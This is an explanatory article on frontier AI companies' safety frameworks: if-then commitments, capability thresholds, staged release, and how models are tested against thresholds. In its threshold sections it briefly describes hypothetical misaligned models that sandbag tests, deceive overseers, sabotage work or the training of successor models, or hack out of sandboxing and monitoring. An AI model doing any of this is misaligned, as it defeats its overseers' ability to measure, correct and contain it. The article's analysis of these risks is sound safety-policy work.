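# Responsible Scaling and Staged Release of Frontier AI Models

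## What safety frameworks are and where they came from

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what protections each ability calls for, and when it would delay training or release. Frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The frameworks cover severe risks such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Other company policies cover most everyday problems, such as wrong answers or offensive text.

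Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). "Scaling" covers any way of making a model more capable, including better tools and prompting as well as bigger training runs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

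### How a company builds and releases a model

Developing a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the company runs a neural network over an enormous body of text, code and images and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Pretraining takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, so stopping before it starts wastes the least.

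Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A company can pause training at this stage too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account in August 2026.

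Internal deployment begins when a company's own staff start using a model to write code and run experiments, often well before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Outsiders cannot know that a company has decided to hold a model back from internal use unless the company reports it.

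Public release is the stopping point most people notice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Even after release, a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, unless it has published the weights.

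Which of these points matters most depends on the danger. If the worry is that customers will misuse a model, the safeguards can wait until release. Safeguards against theft are needed as soon as training produces the weights, because the weights are all a thief needs. A model that might itself attack the systems around it is already dangerous during training. OpenAI's two thresholds roughly follow this logic. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

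### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before it proceeds, and it will delay if it has to. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using one worked example, an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

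The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that this person probably has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that "substantial" might mean a chance above 10 percent. Without details like these, the threshold would be of little use, because a good textbook also helps with biology.

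The test has to show whether a model is near that point. Ideally, testers would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on harmless stand-ins, which is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. Failing them is good evidence that the model can't do the real task, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguard is required once tests suggest the threshold is close.

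In his example, the company must then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. It needs both safeguards because a model that refuses every dangerous request offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away.

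Finally, a developer that cannot provide both safeguards does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because somebody could steal a model that already exists. This consequence is the part of the policy that costs money, and a policy without it is closer to a research plan than to a commitment.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which it published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, has much the same elements and adds accountability. Under that heading, METR asked how outsiders could verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and how the company could avoid rushed or opaque changes to its policy.

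### Why a conditional rule

In 2023 some people wanted a moratorium on AI development, and others thought it far too early to worry. METR pitched responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to both groups, who could support them without first agreeing on when the danger would come. Under an RSP, development continues unless dangerous abilities appear, in which case it stops until protections catch up. Karnofsky made the same case a year later. He argued that people who expect the danger soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while people who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than running some tests.

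Safety frameworks also help companies plan, because a company that has written down its thresholds knows which protections it must finish and roughly by when. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Both METR and Karnofsky also saw company policies as a trial run for regulation, in which companies would learn which tests and safeguards were workable before governments wrote them into law. Karnofsky imagined rules based on proven practices perhaps two years after his essay.

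Some supporters went further and presented the conditional rule as the better kind of pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, criticised pause campaigners for lacking a coherent policy position and presented RSPs as a concrete proposal that tied further scaling to test results. METR was more careful, and edited its statement that same month after readers worried that it might seem to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be "achieved globally and reliably". In the revised text, METR also says that it does not intend RSPs to replace regulation. Its staff held differing views on pauses.

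The case for safety frameworks depends on accurate tests, a condition METR stated in parentheses: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" A test that misses a dangerous ability is arguably worse than no test, because the company then proceeds with a clean result. People would soon stop trusting a test that constantly gave false alarms. Karnofsky accepted that testers will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, and that people who think the risk is both huge and imminent may never find the approach cautious enough. He also thought it a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single moment at which to stop.

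The compromise between the two camps was also easiest to hold while models were far from the thresholds. Close to a threshold, the old disagreement about how dangerous AI is can return as a disagreement about how to interpret test results. When Karnofsky wrote, the best models seemed well short of the thresholds, but that is no longer so. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

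An immediate, unconditional halt would still be hard to adopt. It needs agreement among many companies and governments before it does much good, and it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. Without any rule, companies make each decision under commercial pressure, when delay is most expensive. A conditional rule at least lets them work through some of the argument in advance. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he thought that regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to follow.

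### Conditions on the model, steps in its release

Responsible scaling sets the conditions a company must meet before it builds or uses a stronger model. Staged release means gradually widening access once a model exists, for example from a few testers to selected customers and then to everyone, while the company gathers evidence. Staged release is the older practice: OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, more than four years before the first safety framework.

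The two combine when a company requires different safeguards for different groups of users. Anthropic did this in the second version of its RSP, in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the rules for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a graded set of protections). The company had to put the safeguards through intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break them as an attacker would, before offering general access. Access controls and monitoring together were enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. A model can therefore cross a threshold and still reach a small group before the protections for wider release are finished.

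Restricting access during a slow release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model through the company's own products. It does little to prevent theft, because the weights sit on the same servers however many users the model has.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general account of such policies. The policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter handling rules for more dangerous organisms.

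OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 as a beta version. Under that version, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before and after applying safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, aiming to have it in operation by early 2025. It was a looser document, in which Google DeepMind (2024) described a set of Critical Capability Levels and possible protections but left for later which protections would apply at each level. If a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, which left it considerable discretion.

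Four days later, the number of companies committed to the idea rose from three to sixteen. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and set out how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

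That last promise is as strong as anything in the companies' own policies. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate".

Companies followed through on the Seoul commitments unevenly. By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, do not appear on METR's list. Some published frameworks also lacked a full if-then commitment. In METR's comparison, only six of the twelve combined capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

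The three original frameworks have changed considerably, so anyone judging a past decision needs the version in force on that date. Anthropic has issued nine versions, including a February 2026 rewrite that separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the framework's four ratings to two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again, but its Astra assessment two weeks later still relied on the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of September, describes a framework for training practices as work in progress. Google DeepMind's version list showed 3.1 as the newest version of its framework as of late July 2026.

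| Framework | First version | Latest version found | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

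## Choosing the risks and writing the thresholds

The "if" half of an if-then commitment has to describe a danger precisely enough for someone to test for it before any model has caused it. Companies develop these descriptions through threat modeling, which means working out the specific ways a model could lead to a disaster. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google analyzes the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to complete one of those paths.

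### From a feared harm to a missing step

Biological weapons illustrate the method in outline. The feared harm is a deliberate release with the death toll of a pandemic. A group that wanted this would have to obtain or design an agent, confirm that it works, prepare it in a usable form and spread it. At each step the threat modeler asks who can do this today and what stops everybody else. The obstacles include money, materials, knowledge and judgment, and a model can supply only the last two. The threshold belongs at the step where a group with the intent and the budget would still fail for lack of expertise.

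Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons because different attackers lack different expertise. Someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known weapon lacks ordinary expert help, so the threshold for known weapons is a model that can significantly help such people make or obtain the weapon and use it. A program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities has ordinary expertise but lacks the world-leading specialist it would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of these specialists. The threshold for novel weapons is therefore a model that can do the work of one, from designing the agent to spreading it.

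A threshold like this also needs a fixed baseline. Anthropic compares the program with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares its novices with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would add only a little to the one before, and many small gains could together give users enough help to build a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold.

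Anthropic adopted its current wording for novel weapons only in May 2026. In version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, the threshold was significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, for attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Testers could disagree about whether a good literature search counts as significant help. The May revision specifies scarce expertise as the obstacle and lowers the damage to something comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Testers still can't run the full experiment, but they now know to look for the judgment of a top specialist and to discount general knowledge of biology.

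Threat modeling finds only the routes that somebody thinks of, and this version also assumes that one step is the main obstacle. If attackers face another obstacle besides the missing specialist, such as a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, the threshold will trigger early and the company will pay for safeguards it did not yet need. The more worrying error is the opposite one, in which a model helps a little at every stage without ever replacing a specialist, and a threshold written around the specialist misses it. Google's wording avoids that problem because it depends only on whether the model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, but it requires the tester to estimate that harm.

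### Which risks qualify

Nobody can do this exercise for every conceivable harm, so a company needs a rule for deciding which ones to track. OpenAI has published the most explicit rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk gets its own category, with High and Critical thresholds, only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to the harm.
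- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would undo it.

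Three areas currently pass: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Faster AI research injures nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a sharp acceleration in research could bring new abilities and risks faster than the company could identify and contain them.

A harm that builds up over years fails the last criterion, however large the total, if society could intervene along the way. The measurability criterion is harder to justify. It sensibly stops OpenAI from promising to act on results it cannot obtain, but how easily testers can measure a danger has nothing to do with its severity.

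OpenAI partly addresses this with another list, the Research Categories, which covers five abilities it wants to study before tracking them fully: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently in a test from in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None has a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI's proposed response to long-range autonomy and to undermining safeguards applies only once a model has reached High or Critical in one of the tracked areas. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would therefore trigger little response under this scheme.

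OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk category since 2023 but removed it in April 2025. The category's Critical threshold had been a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the ability.

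Persuasion probably fails OpenAI's criteria on speed and novelty. Propaganda is old, and a campaign that shifts opinion over months leaves time to answer it. Google accepts much the same facts, including that such harm develops more slowly and that social defenses are viable, but it keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation. It treats these facts as reasons to avoid very costly security, while still testing for the ability. OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion therefore follows from how it wrote its criteria. Anyone who thinks a model would be dangerous if it could talk almost anyone into almost anything has good reason to question those criteria.

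### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the three main frameworks as they stood in early December 2026. "Uplift" is how much better an attacker's chances are with a model than without it. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: a substitute for scarce world-class expertise | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Critical: uplift for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: a material risk of significant harm. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
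| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Critical: enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: equivalent to a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical, acceleration: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Critical, automation: does the work of any Google AI research team at comparable cost |
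| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Critical (exploratory): substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Misaligned behavior | Wide access, heavy reliance on the model and some capacity for subterfuge, so that sabotage raising the odds of a global catastrophe is plausible | None; several Research Categories apply | Tracked: enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control |

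"None" means none in that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal obligations, and those may use other categories.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on cybersecurity, for which OpenAI has two detailed thresholds and Anthropic has none. This is at least partly because they define catastrophe differently. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, while OpenAI also includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that shut down a country's banks for a month could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but found the omission odd and thought Anthropic would need to deal with them in practice.

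OpenAI's framework gives a stronger reason to include cyber thresholds. A model that can hack well and act alone for long periods could break through the sandboxing and monitoring that confine it, and OpenAI notes that this could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk. By this argument, a cyber threshold protects the rest of the framework, regardless of how much damage an ordinary cyberattack would do.

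Anthropic and Google include misaligned behavior in their frameworks, but OpenAI sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's threshold depends as much on how people use a model as on what it can do. A model with a moderate capacity for subterfuge becomes a concern once a company relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate how its successors are trained. A company could therefore cross this threshold without training a new model, just by giving an existing one more work.

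Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to cover harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers stealth combined with situational awareness, which is a model's ability to discover and use details of its own setting. Before releasing a model that has reached a Tracked level, Google must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. At the higher Critical levels, it must also support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels, which serve only as a warning that a later model may soon reach a Critical level.

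### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks like one of the most exact in the table because it includes a number. Under its definition, the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings the gains that two years would bring at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's example, a company in a baseline year trains with 3 times as much computing power, or compute, and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. The gains multiply because better algorithms get more out of every unit of compute, so the year's progress is a 9-fold "effective scaleup". A second such year would multiply the total by 9 again, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

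Progress compounds, so if the baseline gain is 9-fold in a year, the gain at r times the baseline rate is 9^r. Doubling the rate therefore gives an 81-fold gain in a year. A company that doubled the 9 instead and set its threshold at 18-fold would declare the threshold crossed when progress had sped up by only about a third (r ≈ 1.3).

Modest uncertainty about the rate of progress leads to a wide range of outcomes because the rate is an exponent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its outside assessment of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. With the example's 9-fold baseline, that interval gives a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

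Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. In Anthropic's numbers, if compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experimental compute matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labor when compute is fixed. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress then takes 9 times the labor. That figure rises over time because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She estimates perhaps 10-fold, with a lot of uncertainty.

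OpenAI's Critical threshold is further off, judging only by speed. It requires a generation of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that rate, a year's progress at the 2024 pace would take about ten weeks. Google gives no figure for "substantially".

### Why Anthropic rewrote the threshold twice

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. That is a hypothetical question about a single model, and nobody can observe the answer directly.

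The April version replaced it with the two routes in the table. The speed route compared Anthropic's progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. It also required that automation, rather than more staff or compute, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic described the change as mostly clarification, with some substantive edits to "better reflect our underlying intent".

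The comparison with a world without AI help soon created its own problem. Suppose ideas are running out, so that without AI a company's annual gain would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. AI tools make up the difference and keep the gain at 9-fold. Progress is now twice as fast as it would have been, which satisfies that part of the April test, yet it isn't accelerating. In July Anthropic decided that a case like this should not count, because the trend might just continue. The current version therefore also requires double the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also tightened the last condition. In April it was enough that continuing the trend could bring even greater acceleration, but now this has to seem likely.

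Anthropic had a good reason for the July change. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and a steady pace doesn't fit that description. But both July edits made the threshold harder to reach, and they took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk assessment covered. A company that edits a threshold while approaching it will attract suspicion even when the edit is right. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

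### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to determine. A company can work out the figure before a run starts, when the run is easiest to cancel, and there is little to dispute afterwards. Several laws use training compute to define which developers they cover.

Training compute is a poor guide to danger, though. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model of a given ability needs a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two, so a fixed limit would let through increasingly capable models. Total compute also doesn't show whether a model has learned a great deal of virology. OpenAI chose not to tie the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework to compute, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does rely on legal compute thresholds, notes the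 difference. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy used compute more narrowly, making a 4-fold rise in effective compute one of the triggers for a new round of comprehensive testing.

A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out this option in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The three researchers consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it addresses what people care about and would let a company compare quite different dangers on one scale.

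Risk thresholds are hard to apply because the risk is hard to estimate. For example, an estimate of how many successful biological attacks a model would add each year might assume that between 1 and 100 people a year have the intent and the means to try, and that the model turns failure into success for between 0.1 and 10 percent of them. These figures are invented, but the ranges are not unreasonably wide for an event with so little history. Multiplying them gives anything from one extra attack in a thousand years to ten a year, and a company could use a range that wide to justify almost any decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this problem, and recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

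### Are capability thresholds too vague to bind?

One weakness of capability thresholds is that informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one, as they did in 2026 over Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project, concluded from METR's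 public assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In an assessment published the day before, it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

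Some of this confusion would have arisen with any threshold, because the measurement of 1.97 was so close to the limit of 2. On the 9-fold baseline, those figures correspond to gains of 76-fold and 81-fold. The rest of the confusion comes from the wording. Two people could both accept the figure of 1.97 and still disagree about whether it is plausible that automation caused the speedup, or whether more acceleration seems likely to follow. Outsiders would find these questions even harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

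So the vagueness objection is largely correct about this threshold, but a risk threshold would not necessarily have done better. Anyone estimating the risk from automated research would need to know how much AI was speeding up the work, which is the point in dispute, and then estimate what the speedup might lead to and how likely that was. The objection is also much weaker against some of the other thresholds. Testers can largely settle by experiment whether a model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. Google's misuse thresholds are more exposed to the objection, because "additional expected harm at severe scale" is a risk threshold without numbers and so has the weaknesses of both kinds of threshold.

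The compromise that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose looks right, but the companies have adopted only half of it, which is to decide by capability. Every threshold in the table rests on a judgment that a given level of capability brings too much risk, and none includes a probability that would let an outsider check that judgment. OpenAI at least states how large a harm has to be to count as severe.

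Vagueness also matters less when a company decides in advance what it will do in doubtful cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In practice, OpenAI has sometimes treated doubt as a reason to act. It disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model, weeks before it confirmed them. Google writes the same default into its stealth threshold, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic's automated-research threshold mostly works the other way. It counts as uncrossed until Anthropic determines that the doubling itself is happening or on its way, although automation only has to be a plausible cause of the speedup.

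## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

Once a company has set a threshold, it has to determine whether each new model has reached it. Its testers decide that a model is due for assessment, draw out the best performance they can, run automated tests, bring in experts and sometimes volunteers, and write a conclusion. Most of the difficulties arise because testers can observe only what a model does in a test, whereas the threshold concerns what it could do for a determined attacker, perhaps months later.

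### What a failed test proves

A model that fails a set of hacking challenges may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to try, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Only a lack of skill puts the model below the threshold. In the other cases, the model may still be above it, and a company that takes the failure as proof of inability could judge a dangerous model safe and release it.

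Some companies have put the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic needed a convincing account of how attackers might use the model and strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to demonstrate that its own researchers could not get useful results with an attacker's resources, and forecast how far scores might rise before the next round of testing.

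In 2025, Anthropic decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Claude Opus 4 and activated its stronger safeguards as a precaution (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Similarly, when Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its default is to label the model as having reached it and apply safeguards accordingly.

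This default gives a company a reason to pay for good tests, since poor tests leave it building safeguards it may not need. The default depends on the company admitting when its evidence falls short, which is easier when the safeguards are nearly ready.

### Deciding when to test

A test result showing that a model is below a threshold goes out of date as the company keeps training the model or as people find better ways to use it. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests on a schedule and raise a concern at a set level below the threshold, so that the model does not cross it unnoticed between rounds.

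Anthropic's testing schedule from October 2024 is a useful example, although it no longer applies. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least 4-fold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation with the efficiency of the algorithms. A 4-fold rise means the model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as it would have if Anthropic had quadrupled the old model's training compute. Anthropic had no such measure for the other improvements, so it used elapsed time.

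If effective compute grows G-fold in a year, a K-fold rise takes 12 × ln K / ln G months. The table uses the baseline of 9-fold yearly growth from Anthropic's example of doubled progress, and the 81-fold yearly growth that counts as double that pace.

| Growth per year | Time to grow 4-fold | Time to grow 6-fold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
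| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

At the slower pace, the six-month limit triggers a new round of testing before the compute rule does. At the faster pace, the compute rule triggers it first, and a company that tested only every six months would let effective compute grow 9-fold between rounds.

The 6-fold column matters because Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer of that size. A model that passed was supposed to remain below the threshold even after a further 6-fold rise in effective compute. Designing such a test requires using the current model's performance to predict what a model with 6 times the effective compute will be able to do. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it could not make that prediction with confidence using its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation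 and rough predictions instead. The revised policy replaced the fixed buffer with an informal forecast.

The same review lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had finished a round three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is fair, but the change also doubled how long a model could improve before the calendar rule required another test.

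Since February 2026, Anthropic's publication deadlines have determined when it assesses its models. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither requirement defines "significantly" with a number. The old compute rule was hard to measure, and Anthropic called it an open research question, but it would have required a new round of testing during a sudden acceleration without anyone having to judge the change significant.

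Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses an alert threshold as a buffer. The alert should come early enough that no model reaches the Critical level before the next full assessment, so the right gap between the alert threshold and the Critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyzes how close it is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the model still seems far from the Critical level, the plan may include resetting the alert.

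Google's cybersecurity alert no longer gives much warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, according to a model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes AI companies' documents. Google concluded that none of them had reached the Critical level. Because every new model sets off the alert, Google needs other tests to identify which ones are close to that level.

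### Getting the model's best performance

Testers have to elicit as much from a model as a realistic attacker could. An attacker might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals with a prompt, so Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests on versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what an attacker could add with expert prompting and better software around the model.

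Whether a model passes a test can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. In the cyber tests described in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model could run code and search the web, and the software around it prompted it to revise its plans. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in 10 tries (1 − 0.98^10) and a 98 percent chance in 200. The 98 percent figure is the right one for an attacker who can keep trying, but the 2 percent figure matters more if the attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because a failure would alert the victim.

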